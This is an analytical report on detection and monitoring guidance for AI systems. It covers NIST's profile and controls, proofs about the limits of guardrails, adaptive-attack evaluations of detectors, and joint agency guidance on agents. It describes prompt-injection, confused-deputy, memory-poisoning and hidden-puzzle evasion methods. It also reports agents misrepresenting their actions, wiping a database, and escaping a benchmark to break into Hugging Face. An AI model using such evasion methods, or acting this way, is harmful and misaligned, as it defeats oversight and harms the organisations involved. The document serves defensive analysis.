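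An organisation also needs criteria for deciding when suspicious activity becomes an incident (DE.AE-08). NIST considers standard practice sufficient for this, but under the Respond function it advises organisations to set criteria for assessing AI-related incidents and to create new categories for them. The advice under Respond is more convincing. Suppose the bank asks customers to confirm every payment to a new account, and a customer declines the payment that the doctored invoice requested. No money has left the account, but the hidden instruction got the assistant to act. If the bank declares an incident only when a customer loses money, it won't investigate, and the same instruction may succeed with a customer who confirms without reading.

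NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, sets out voluntary incident practices for AI training and evaluation, including a detection stage. NIST had discussed AI incidents more broadly with over 400 people at a workshop in May. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists further work on monitoring, collecting evidence and how developers, deployers and users should divide their responsibilities. That division may matter most for the bank and its supplier, because the Profile gives both companies the same list of outcomes without specifying which company should achieve each one.

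### Criticism and revision of the Profile

NIST discussed the draft Profile at a workshop on 14 January 2026. According to NIST's *Reflections from the Second NIST Cyber AI Profile Workshop*, participants supported the project and said it filled a gap, but asked for many changes. They wanted use cases, more examples involving agents, and a filterable workbook and machine-readable version of the draft, whose tables span some seventy pages. Participants also described testing AI systems as a common difficulty, and did not settle who should be accountable for the results of AI security.

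Participants asked NIST not to make the Profile too specific, because the technology changes quickly and detailed guidance would soon be out of date. They also said that organisations, especially small ones, needed resources to help them put the advice into practice. These requests are hard to satisfy together, particularly for detection. "Monitor for anomalous behaviour" will still be sound advice in ten years, but it is too general for a small company to set up an alert from. A list of suspicious tool calls would be more useful to that company, but it might be incomplete within a year.

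NIST's answer is partly to put the detail in the controls instead. It could also keep the Profile stable and publish dated examples separately, so that readers could see how old each one was. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), the official record of the discussion, appeared in August and lists the Profile's stability over time among the main themes, along with governance and the need for consistent terms.

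The workshop and the public consultation together produced more than 1,400 comments. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May 2026 to discuss them. The first dealt with how to clarify the Profile's priorities and considerations, according to the invitation (NIST, 2026). That clarification would be a good place to explain why an outcome can be a high priority yet need no AI-specific advice.

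When NIST released the preliminary draft, it planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026. That draft would also be open to comment, so a final version is some way off. The project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Organisations can use the December 2025 text in the meantime, but NIST warns that it may change significantly.

### Who has to use the catalogue of controls

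The third layer is Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and Circular A-130, a White House budget office policy, require US federal agencies to use it for their information systems, including systems that contractors run for them. National security systems, such as those of the intelligence agencies, follow separate rules. For everyone else, the catalogue is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it. Many organisations already use it, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*.

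An agency doesn't have to apply every control. It first rates the harm that a security failure in the system could do as low, moderate or high. NIST provides a baseline, or starting set of controls, for each level, and the agency adapts it. An overlay is a ready-made adaptation for a particular technology or situation. It contains selected controls, with changes or explanations, and may fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

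NIST is preparing overlays for five uses of AI: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. So far it has outlined only the overlay for predictive AI, which includes models that sort or forecast, such as the small classifier in front of the bank's assistant. The assistant's language model would come under a later overlay.

The work is behind schedule. NIST intended to publish the first full drafts by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. Its project page, updated on 20 October, lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and the outline from January. An agency that runs a chatbot today must therefore apply the general controls and work out for itself what they mean for a language model.

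### One control, from general to AI-specific

SI-04(02) is the control most directly relevant to detection. SI stands for "System and Information Integrity", SI-04 is the general control on system monitoring, and the number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens a control. This one calls for automated tools and mechanisms that analyse events in near real time, so storing logs for a yearly review would not satisfy it. It is part of the moderate baseline, which means federal agencies normally have to apply it to any system in which a failure could do serious harm.

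The general control applies to any computer system. For example, a tool might flag that someone has logged in from two countries within ten minutes, or that a server has begun sending large files abroad at night. In its outline, NIST assumes that an organisation already has tools to analyse its ordinary IT activity, and extends the control to AI in three ways.

The tools are to track all interactions with the datasets and algorithms used in training, and all activity involving the model once it is in use. They are also to identify attempts to poison or evade the model, and to detect activity "outside of established parameters for the model responses", which may come from someone trying to extract information about the model. The tools are to alert the appropriate staff according to priorities and thresholds that the organisation sets.

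To use the phrase about established parameters, an operator has to turn it into numbers. Suppose the top probability from the bank's classifier is normally below 0.7 for 3 per cent of messages. An account that sends 200 messages would then have about six below that level, and chance alone would almost never produce more than fifteen. If sixty of the 200 fall below 0.7, the sender may be exploring the boundary between two topics, which is a good way to learn how the classifier decides. A customer who writes in Welsh could produce the same pattern, so a person would still have to look at the messages.

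NIST's outline overstates how well tools can detect data poisoning. A tool that tracks every interaction with a dataset would detect an intruder's edit, but it would accept poisoned data delivered by a contractor, as would a hash check. The outline doesn't explain how automated methods would recognise poisoned data that arrives by an approved route.

The outline links this control to only one attack in the taxonomy, model extraction (NISTAML.031), although the text also names poisoning and evasion. A team searching the overlay by attack number for ways to detect poisoning would miss this control. Consultation on the draft should correct this kind of error.

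A more important limit is that only part of each control in the catalogue is binding. The requirement states what an organisation must do, and the discussion only explains it. In the outline, all the AI-specific text for SI-04(02) is in the discussion, and the requirement is unchanged. The same is true of the other ten examples, except that one also suggests how often to scan for vulnerabilities. If the final overlay keeps this structure, agencies will have to analyse events automatically, but only the discussion will explain what that means for a model. An agency whose tools examined logins and network traffic but never the model's answers could argue that it had met the requirement. An assessor could reply that the model is part of the system, and that the discussion explains what monitoring a model involves. NIST could settle the matter by adding a sentence about models to the requirement,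 which its method allows.

The outline's advice on unauthorised commands, SI-03(08), needs more careful revision. NIST recommends that organisations examine incoming data for system-level commands, much as they identify SQL injection. This works when the command is in a formal language that a program can parse. But one of the outline's two examples is a system that screens job applicants' CVs, and David C used a CV to explain why prompt injection is not like SQL injection. If the screening system contains a language model, an applicant can write the instruction in ordinary English, and a program that looks for formal commands will not detect it. The rest of the advice is sounder. NIST observes that a command that fails to run is still worth noticing, because the attacker can learn from the system's response and try again.

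## NIST's proof on the limits of filters and detectors

In its outline of controls, NIST assumes that automated tools can identify attempts to evade a model. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency, argues that no fixed set of tools can stop every such attempt. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) applies a theorem of logic to guardrails, the rules and filters meant to keep an AI system from doing what its operator forbids. The magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in May 2026, and in June NIST used it to argue that organisations should monitor and update their AI systems continuously.

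The advice is good, but the theorem does little to support it. The theorem concerns how far a forbidden prompt can be compressed, not whether a filter can recognise one. Tests of real detectors are better evidence for the advice.

### The policy, the forbidden prompts and the checker

The policy, Π, is an organisation's set of rules about what users may ask. The forbidden set, Γ, contains all prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The checker, C, takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. Vassilev uses the checker to represent all of a system's guardrails, from cleaning training data to filtering answers.

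The bank's policy might forbid requests for another customer's account details. Γ would then contain "What is my neighbour's balance?" and every other way of asking for the same thing. T could be "this prompt is in Γ". Vassilev gives an example like this when introducing the checker, but the proof uses a different statement.

That statement comes from Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms can be listed by a program and is strong enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Chaitin applied the idea to the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A very short program can print "ab" half a million times, so that string has low complexity, but a million letters typed at random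 probably have no program much shorter than the text itself.

Showing that a string has low complexity is easy because one short program that prints it is enough, but showing that it has high complexity requires ruling out every short program, including those that run for a very long time before printing anything.

### The proof

Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest prompt. But an attacker could put a harmless question about the weather in front of that prompt and tell the model to ignore the question. The result would be longer and still forbidden, which is a contradiction.

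Now choose a number n. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. They cannot produce all of an infinite set, so infinitely many forbidden prompts are left over. For each of these, the following statement is true:

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits, or K(x) > n.

A search program can then go through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, giving each combination to the checker. It prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T, then stops. The program consists of some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down.

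Suppose the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is one million. Writing down n takes 20 bits, so the whole program is 10,020 bits long. If it ever stopped, it would have printed a prompt that no program of a million bits or less can print. That is a contradiction, because the program is itself shorter than a million bits, so it never stops. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of T for any forbidden prompt, although T is true of infinitely many of them.

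The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the checker never accepts a proof of something false, which *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) states explicitly for Chaitin's result. The second is that a program can list the forbidden prompts, since the search goes through them one by one. Real detectors don't meet the first assumption, because they estimate how likely an attack is and are sometimes wrong.

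### Prompts of limited length

Real models accept prompts only up to the size of their context window, the amount of text they can process at once. Vassilev's second theorem covers this case. The forbidden set is now finite, so the programs of n bits or less may be able to output every prompt in it. If they can, T is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of T, but a checker should reject false statements, and in this case no true statement is left unverified.

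If some forbidden prompts remain, the search argument still works as long as n is larger than the size of the search program. This condition is harder to meet than it looks because the context window limits n. A window of a million tokens, at Vassilev's average of four characters each, holds about 32 million bits. A program can always print a prompt by containing its whole text, so no prompt that fits in the window has a complexity much above 32 million bits, and n has to be below that.

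A search program of 10,020 bits leaves plenty of room for a suitable n. But the program must include the checker and the method for listing forbidden prompts. If either relies on a language model with eight billion 16-bit parameters, the program takes up 128 billion bits, and no suitable n exists unless someone can compress the model by a factor of about 4,000.

If prompt length is limited, a perfect filter is also possible in principle. It would be a table that marks every prompt that fits in the context window as allowed or forbidden. Only its size makes the table impossible to build.

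### From the theorem to the policy

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST told the public that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules. This may well be true of today's language models, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The checker cannot verify how compressible certain forbidden prompts are, but a filter does not need that information to block them.

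Suppose the bank blocks every message longer than 2,000 characters. The forbidden set is infinite, but a filter that counts characters enforces the policy without error. Vassilev's theorem also applies here, because the checker cannot verify the complexity of infinitely many of the blocked messages, though the filter still stops them all.

The definition of Γ is also a problem. If Γ contains the prompts that the system actually blocks, a prompt that gets past the guardrails is not in Γ, and the theorem does not apply to it. If Γ contains the prompts that the system ought to block, the proof assumes that a program can list them all. Anyone with that program could confirm that a prompt is forbidden by waiting for it to appear on the list. The wait might be impractically long, but the theorem puts no time limit on the checker either.

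Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, develops Vassilev's idea and leaves a similar gap in the argument. Hasan proves that above some value of n, a verifier can never prove the combined statement that an AI system's behaviour complies with a policy and has complexity greater than n. From this, Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviour. But the combined statement is unprovable because Chaitin's theorem rules out proving the part about complexity, so the verifier might still be able to prove compliance in every case.

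The threshold in Chaitin's theorem also does not measure how good a checker is. Raatikainen showed that it depends on how one numbers the possible programs, and that for any formal system, some numbering makes the threshold zero. A developer could greatly improve a filter without changing the threshold.

Under some policies, no filter can judge every case correctly. Suppose the bank's assistant could run code, and the policy forbade any program that would ever send customer data outside the bank. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) gives the standard result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program sends no data and we add a last line that sends customer data outside the bank, the new program breaks the policy exactly when the original would have stopped. A filter that judged every program correctly could therefore determine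 whether any program stops, which no algorithm can do.

*What AI Cannot Solve* points out that such limits concern guarantees for all inputs. Many individual cases remain solvable. The bank could also block every program that contains a command to send data, which would miss nothing but would block some harmless programs.

### A theorem that counts false alarms

Vassilev's theorem does not require the guardrails to let any honest customer through, and a filter that blocks everything never misses an attack. The theorem therefore cannot describe the trade-off operators face between missed attacks and false alarms. As the example of the bank's supplier showed, even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can produce a hundred false alarms for every real one.

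Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit that does account for false alarms, since they require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability. They show that for some language models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that any filter much faster than the model will fail to distinguish from innocent ones. Such a filter can block more of the harmful prompts only by also blocking more of the innocent ones.

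The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve. In one kind, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes. The maker knows the primes and can use them to compute the answer faster, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help much.

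The attacker hides the puzzle in the choice of words. Suppose a polite question has twenty places where either of two words, such as "hi" or "hello", would fit equally well. If one word stands for 0 and the other for 1, the question carries 20 bits and still looks ordinary. The model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction inside. A filter that spends much less time on each question than the model can't solve the puzzle in that time.

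This theorem is much closer to the problem of detection, but it relies on the cryptographic assumption that such puzzles exist. It also shows only that some models are impossible to protect in this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived manner, and the bank's supplier has no reason to build such a model. The theorem does rule out a filter that takes little compute and is guaranteed to work for any model it is placed in front of.

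Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's answers, but only where the harm is hard to judge. They note that such a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. For example, the bank can easily check whether a customer has confirmed the account number on a payment, but would find it much harder to check whether a paragraph of mortgage advice is subtly misleading.

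### The practical argument

Vassilev also makes a practical argument that does not depend on the theorem. An organisation can write only a finite number of rules, but there are endless ways to word a request, many of them ambiguous. "How do people get round the identity check?" could come from a worried customer, a journalist or a thief, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which.

Testing cannot find every prompt that gets past a filter or detector, because there are far too many possible prompts. The 26 letters and a space alone can form more than 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters. Most are gibberish, but even a tiny fraction of them would be too many to test, and context windows allow far longer prompts.

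Vassilev also points out that the proof does not help attackers find a prompt that works. Defenders can therefore make progress by searching for such prompts and adding rules against them. In its June release, NIST recommends constant red-teaming, continuous guardrail updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

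Some evidence suggests that developers can make attacks harder. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is a large improvement, but a determined criminal could still easily spend several hours on an attack. The report adds that protection varies across companies.

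### How detectors perform when attackers adapt

Many developers test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. This overstates its strength, because a real attacker who fails can try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

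Four of the 12 were detectors, separate programs that classify text as safe or unsafe. An automated attacker proposed prompts, received the detector's verdict and confidence score, and refined the most promising attempts. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three detectors and 71 per cent against the fourth. Many of the successful prompts looked like routine office instructions, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging many more harmless messages.

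These were severe conditions. The attackers had a lot of computing power, and Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could fail at all, not how much effort it would take to defeat. An operator that hides confidence scores, as the NCSC advises, denies attackers some of the help they had in these tests. But secrecy is only a partial defence. Attacks on another defence, which relied on attackers not knowing how it worked, succeeded 76 per cent of the time without that knowledge and 95 per cent with it. In a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

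Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, gave their attacker only ten attempts at each of 300 harmful tasks. They also measured how often each defence refused harmless requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the results in per cent were:

| Defence | Success on fixed prompts | Success within ten attempts | Harmless requests refused |
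|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 9.6 |
| Reminder of the safety rules | 23.3 | 60.3 | 10.8 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 20.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 |
| Marking, reminder and a check of the answer | 9.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 |

The strongest defence cut the attacker's success rate from 74.3 to 45.0 per cent, but doubled the share of harmless requests refused. Those requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the bank's ordinary customers would probably be refused less often.

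Most of the increase came from more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 9.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 64 per cent of the time. The measured figure is lower, probably because some tasks are hard on every attempt. An attacker who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 tasks against the strongest defence. The operator therefore needs to notice repeated failures from the same account, even if the replies are hidden.

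An earlier version of this defence used a detector to decide which prompts needed protection. It labelled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those prompts accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the detector and applied the protection to every prompt.

Defences do worse as attackers make more attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker try to extract three secrets from a model's instructions, making ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, none of the defended systems had failed completely. By round 300, every defence that relied on a model to recognise or resist the attack had leaked severely. A detector that screened incoming messages was the first to fail, in round 39, after fewer than 400 attacks.

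One defence, ordinary software that blocked any answer containing text from the secret instructions, had no recorded leaks in repeated runs of 5,000 attacks. But Deep and colleagues also measured leaks by searching for matching text, so an answer that disclosed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and counted as safe. Most of the team also works for Swept AI, whose tools they recommend. Still, a fixed check on answers has an advantage, because an attacker's instructions cannot override it.

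Some of the models in these experiments are small or have since been replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the bank would see today. The gap between results on fixed and adaptive tests is likely to last longer, because it comes mainly from giving the attacker more chances.

### What a guideline can reasonably demand

If a guideline demanded an outcome, such as detecting every attack, no operator of a language model could honestly promise it while still serving its customers, and no assessor could confirm it. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test's failure to break a defence does not prove that the defence is secure.

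Narrower outcomes are reasonable if ordinary software can enforce them, as with the bank's rule that customers must confirm every payment to a new account.

A guideline can also require a process, for example that operators search for new attacks, update their filters and review their alarms. An assessor can check that this happens, and the requirement remains useful as attacks change. But a bank could run the same 300 test prompts every month and learn very little, so the process should include attackers who know the defence and may try again after a failure.

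A measured detection rate would show whether the process works, but it means little without the test conditions. A supplier that reports "95 per cent of attacks detected" should also state how many attempts the attackers had, what they knew about the defence, and how many harmless messages the detector flagged at the same setting. A guideline could require these details without setting a single threshold for every organisation.

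The bank also needs a large enough sample. If 300 independent attacks all fail, it can be about 95 per cent confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.01 per cent, it needs about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms, which is less than a day's traffic. The attack result applies only to attackers like those in the test, so the bank has to repeat the test when new methods appear.

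The most reasonable requirement is that operators regularly run adaptive tests and report the results. They should have to guarantee specific outcomes only for actions that software can check. The bank could then compare how well suppliers' detectors work after a hundred attempts to get past them, and a supplier that had tested only the first attempt would have to disclose that.

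## Joint guidance on AI agents, May 2026

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its advice on monitoring is more detailed than anything in the joint documents of 2023 to 2025, but all of it is still only recommended. The agencies want operators to notice unintended harm by an agent as well as attacks.

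### Five kinds of risk and the advice on low-risk tasks

The agencies sort agent risks into five kinds. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone steals its credentials. Design and configuration risks come from unsafe set-up, such as a system that checks permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on an outdated approval. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues a goal in ways its designers did not foresee, or when an attacker manipulates it. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks arise when a result depends on many small decisions and the logs are scattered, so nobody can establish what caused it.

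The agencies' main advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could be dropped. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition last modified in September, still includes this advice.

The bank's assistant does not fit this advice, because payments are not low-risk and transaction records are sensitive. A bank that followed the advice literally would be left with a chatbot that answers general questions about mortgages. But much of the guidance concerns riskier uses. The agencies describe how to expand an agent's access in phases and when a person should approve its high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. They seem to expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than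 they advise, and they note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

The wording on monitoring varies in strength. In the conclusion, the agencies call rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", and in its announcement the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) writes that deployments "need to enforce" continuous monitoring. In the chapter on operating agents, the agencies write only that operators "should" monitor, and they list the detailed items under the heading "Recommended best practices". In a disclaimer, they add that the material is general and that they accept no liability for it.

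### The procurement agent

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an imagined organisation that uses a procurement agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.

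An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The tool has little access of its own, but the agent acts on what the tool sends it, so the attacker effectively gains the agent's access. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments without triggering any alerts.

Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy," in which someone with few privileges misuses a trusted program that has many. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) names it as the main security risk for agents that run computer networks, which may receive the misleading text in a support ticket. In the bank's case, the author of the doctored invoice has no access to the customer's account, but the assistant does.

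The agent's log is little help in detecting the attack. Suppose it contains the entry "procurement agent, payment 8841, £9,000, approved, 14:06". The entry is accurate, but a legitimate payment would produce the same one. It identifies the account that acted but not the source of the request, so a reviewer who read every line would find nothing wrong. The agencies write that such logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

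A second record that the agent does not write can reveal the fraud. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email was sent. But the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that email, so the firm's claim is false. Zhao's test requires an approval that covers the particular recipient and attachment.

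The procurement agent needs a similar arrangement, in which the payment system releases money only if a named person has approved that payee and that amount. If the organisation has given the agent a standing right to approve any payment, comparing the records cannot reveal fraud, because the permission covers fraudulent payments too.

Signing the log doesn't solve the problem either because, as Zhao points out, a signature protects existing entries but cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. This matters for agents because, as the agencies warn, tools may act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors.

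Detectors that learn normal behaviour are likely to detect attacks late. The agencies write that such detectors fail to recognise an attacker using an agent's identity until "a confirmed anomaly surfaces". Suppose the procurement agent approves about 200 payments a day, and the detector raises an alarm at more than 245 payments in a day or at any payment above £20,000. An attacker who adds two payments of £9,000 a day stays well below both limits and collects £540,000 in thirty days. The organisation may not discover the fraud until an auditor cannot find what it bought. If the operator recalculates the baseline every month, the detector will start to treat the fraudulent payments as normal.

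Trend Micro describes a real attack with some of the same features. An attacker compromised a Context.ai application that had access to Google Workspace accounts and eventually reached Vercel, a company that hosts websites. Attackers in such cases use permissions legitimately granted to an application, and Trend Micro says this rarely triggers standard detection controls.

### Records beyond inputs and outputs

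The agencies advise operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, "not just the inputs and outputs". They list user prompts, tool calls, interactions with memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. The log should also show which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved, and the results of tool use should be readable by people.

Memory is the least familiar item on the list. Many agents store notes for later use. A forged email in March might lead the procurement agent to note that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent might not use that note until it pays the supplier in April. The records of the April task would contain nothing hostile. An investigator could trace the payment to the email only if the operator had also logged when the agent wrote and read the note and where the information came from.

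The agent's internal reasoning is harder to record because the bank's supplier may withhold it to hinder copying. The reasoning may also be misleading. The agencies warn that some AI systems misrepresent their own actions, so an investigator can use a written explanation as a lead, but it is poor proof of what the agent did.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains a similar list and adds the plans an agent rejected. It also divides the work more clearly than the agencies do. Developers build the logging, deployers configure it and set alerts, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent. The agencies address their advice on operation to "vendors and operators" together, so the bank and its supplier would have to settle by contract who records what.

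### Changes of identity and privilege

The guidance also advises operators to log every change in an agent's identity or privileges, and to audit regularly for "drift, impersonation or misconfiguration". Drift here means access grows over time. The bank might let its assistant read mortgage files for a trial in May and forget to withdraw the permission in June. Impersonation means someone else acts under the agent's identity, for instance with a stolen key. A misconfiguration might give the assistant access to every customer's transactions instead of only those of the customer it is serving.

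To make these changes visible, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, preventing agents from changing their own privileges, listing approved agents in a registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. Many organisations could not make this comparison today. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82 per cent of enterprises had found previously unknown AI agents in their systems. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey, so the figure may be high.

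Privilege changes are good triggers for alerts because they are rare. If the bank changes its assistant's permissions twice a month, staff can check every change, which they could not do with 50,000 messages a day. But the attacker in the procurement scenario never needs a new privilege, so this alert would not go off.

### What should raise an alert

The agencies recommend several kinds of alert but set no thresholds. Applied to the procurement agent, they have different weaknesses:

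| Reason for the alert | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or behavioural baseline is broken | A payment to an account the organisation has never paid | Fraud that keeps to usual amounts and known suppliers |
| Stated intention and action differ | The agent reports reading a contract, but the log shows that it edited the contract | A deceived agent that openly states it will pay |
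| The current goal differs from the approved one | "Renew contracts at last year's price" has become "renew at any price" | Fraud that fits within the approved goal |
| Independent monitors disagree | The agent reports three payments and the bank statement shows four | Fraudulent payments that appear in both records |

Comparing goals has an advantage over the other checks because the agencies want it done before the agent acts. The others may come too late unless the operator runs them beforehand too. The agencies suggest that an anomaly could pause the agent as well as alert staff, and that unexpected behaviour could automatically reduce its permissions. Automatic pauses work well for a procurement agent, since most invoices can wait an hour, but less well for the bank's assistant when a customer needs to report a stolen card.

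### When a person must step in

For the most harmful actions, the agencies rely on human approval instead of detection. They advise operators to block any high-impact action by an agent, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records, until a person approves it. They also advise operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and say that the designer or operator, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

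Speed is a strong reason for this. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions PocketOS, a startup whose production database an AI agent wiped in nine seconds. Even an accurate alert four seconds in would have come too late to help.

The agencies advise operators to hold requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the whole file system, so it does both, and the deletion may destroy the evidence of another attack. The agencies also recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, which would prevent the deletion even if a reviewer approved it.

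### Storage, privacy and staff

The agencies don't estimate what all this costs, but they acknowledge that agents produce very large logs with much repetition, which makes useful signals harder to find.

Much of the repetition arises because, at each step, the software typically sends the model the task so far plus whatever is new. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. A log that stores the full input every time holds 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 30), or 930,000 tokens, about 3.7 megabytes of text. A log that stores only the new text holds 60,000 tokens, or 0.24 megabytes. At 50,000 tasks a day, the full log takes up 186 gigabytes a day and the shorter one 12. The agencies presumably have this kind of saving in mind when they recommend "storage-efficient logging methods". The shorter log is adequate only if an investigator can rebuild each full input from it, which is impossible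 if the software shortened or summarised earlier steps and nobody recorded how.

Privacy is a harder problem. The agencies warn that agents bring together prompts, internal documents and the secret keys for other services, which makes them attractive targets. A complete log creates a second copy of all this. An operator can automatically remove keys before storing an entry, but removing personal details may also remove the explanation for what an agent did. For example, a customer's description of a divorce may explain an unusual payment. The British guide to the AI security code advised against keeping a chatbot's full prompts in most cases, so an operator following both documents has to decide which tasks are risky enough to justify the fuller record.

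Staff are probably the largest cost. The agencies admit that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. If the bank's assistant prepares 2,000 payments a day and an employee spends three minutes on each, approval takes 100 hours, about fourteen people's working day. If only the 100 payments to new accounts need approval, it takes five hours. The bank could also ask customers to approve their own payments, since they know whom they mean to pay and their time costs the bank nothing. But a person who approves every request without reading it adds little protection, and Zhao notes that even complete records cannot show what an approver understood.

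### The position of industry

Companies and trade associations had given their views two months earlier, when NIST asked for advice on securing agents and received more than 80 substantive comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises the comments. The most common request was to extend existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate one for agents, and the six agencies later took the same view.

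Few objected to monitoring itself. TechNet (2026), a trade association, wrote that developers and deployers should build in robust logging and monitoring. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did, a distinction missing from the procurement agent's log.

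Commenters disagreed about how prescriptive guidance should be. Several trade associations wanted it to remain voluntary and non-prescriptive. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small companies. This objection has some force against the May guidance, because a company of five people can log its agent's tool calls but is unlikely to run several independent monitoring systems and regular red-team exercises. Other commenters, including the data company Splunk, pointed out that standards for logging what agents do are still underdeveloped, so a small company cannot simply buy a product that meets them.

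Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts, government buyers and insurers to treat a published NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, even though it is voluntary. Courts, buyers and insurers could do the same with guidance endorsed by the security agencies of five governments, despite its disclaimer.

### The Australian notices of July and August

The Australian agency has since applied the guidance to two incidents. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described how OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The models looked for the benchmark's solution outside the test. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data.

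The monitoring advice in the notice is a shorter version of the May text. Under the notice, organisations should be able to see what an agent is doing throughout a task. This "may include" live monitoring, alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt the agent. The notice is more encouraging about adoption, recommending that organisations start with lower-risk uses and then expand, whereas the May guidance advises them to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

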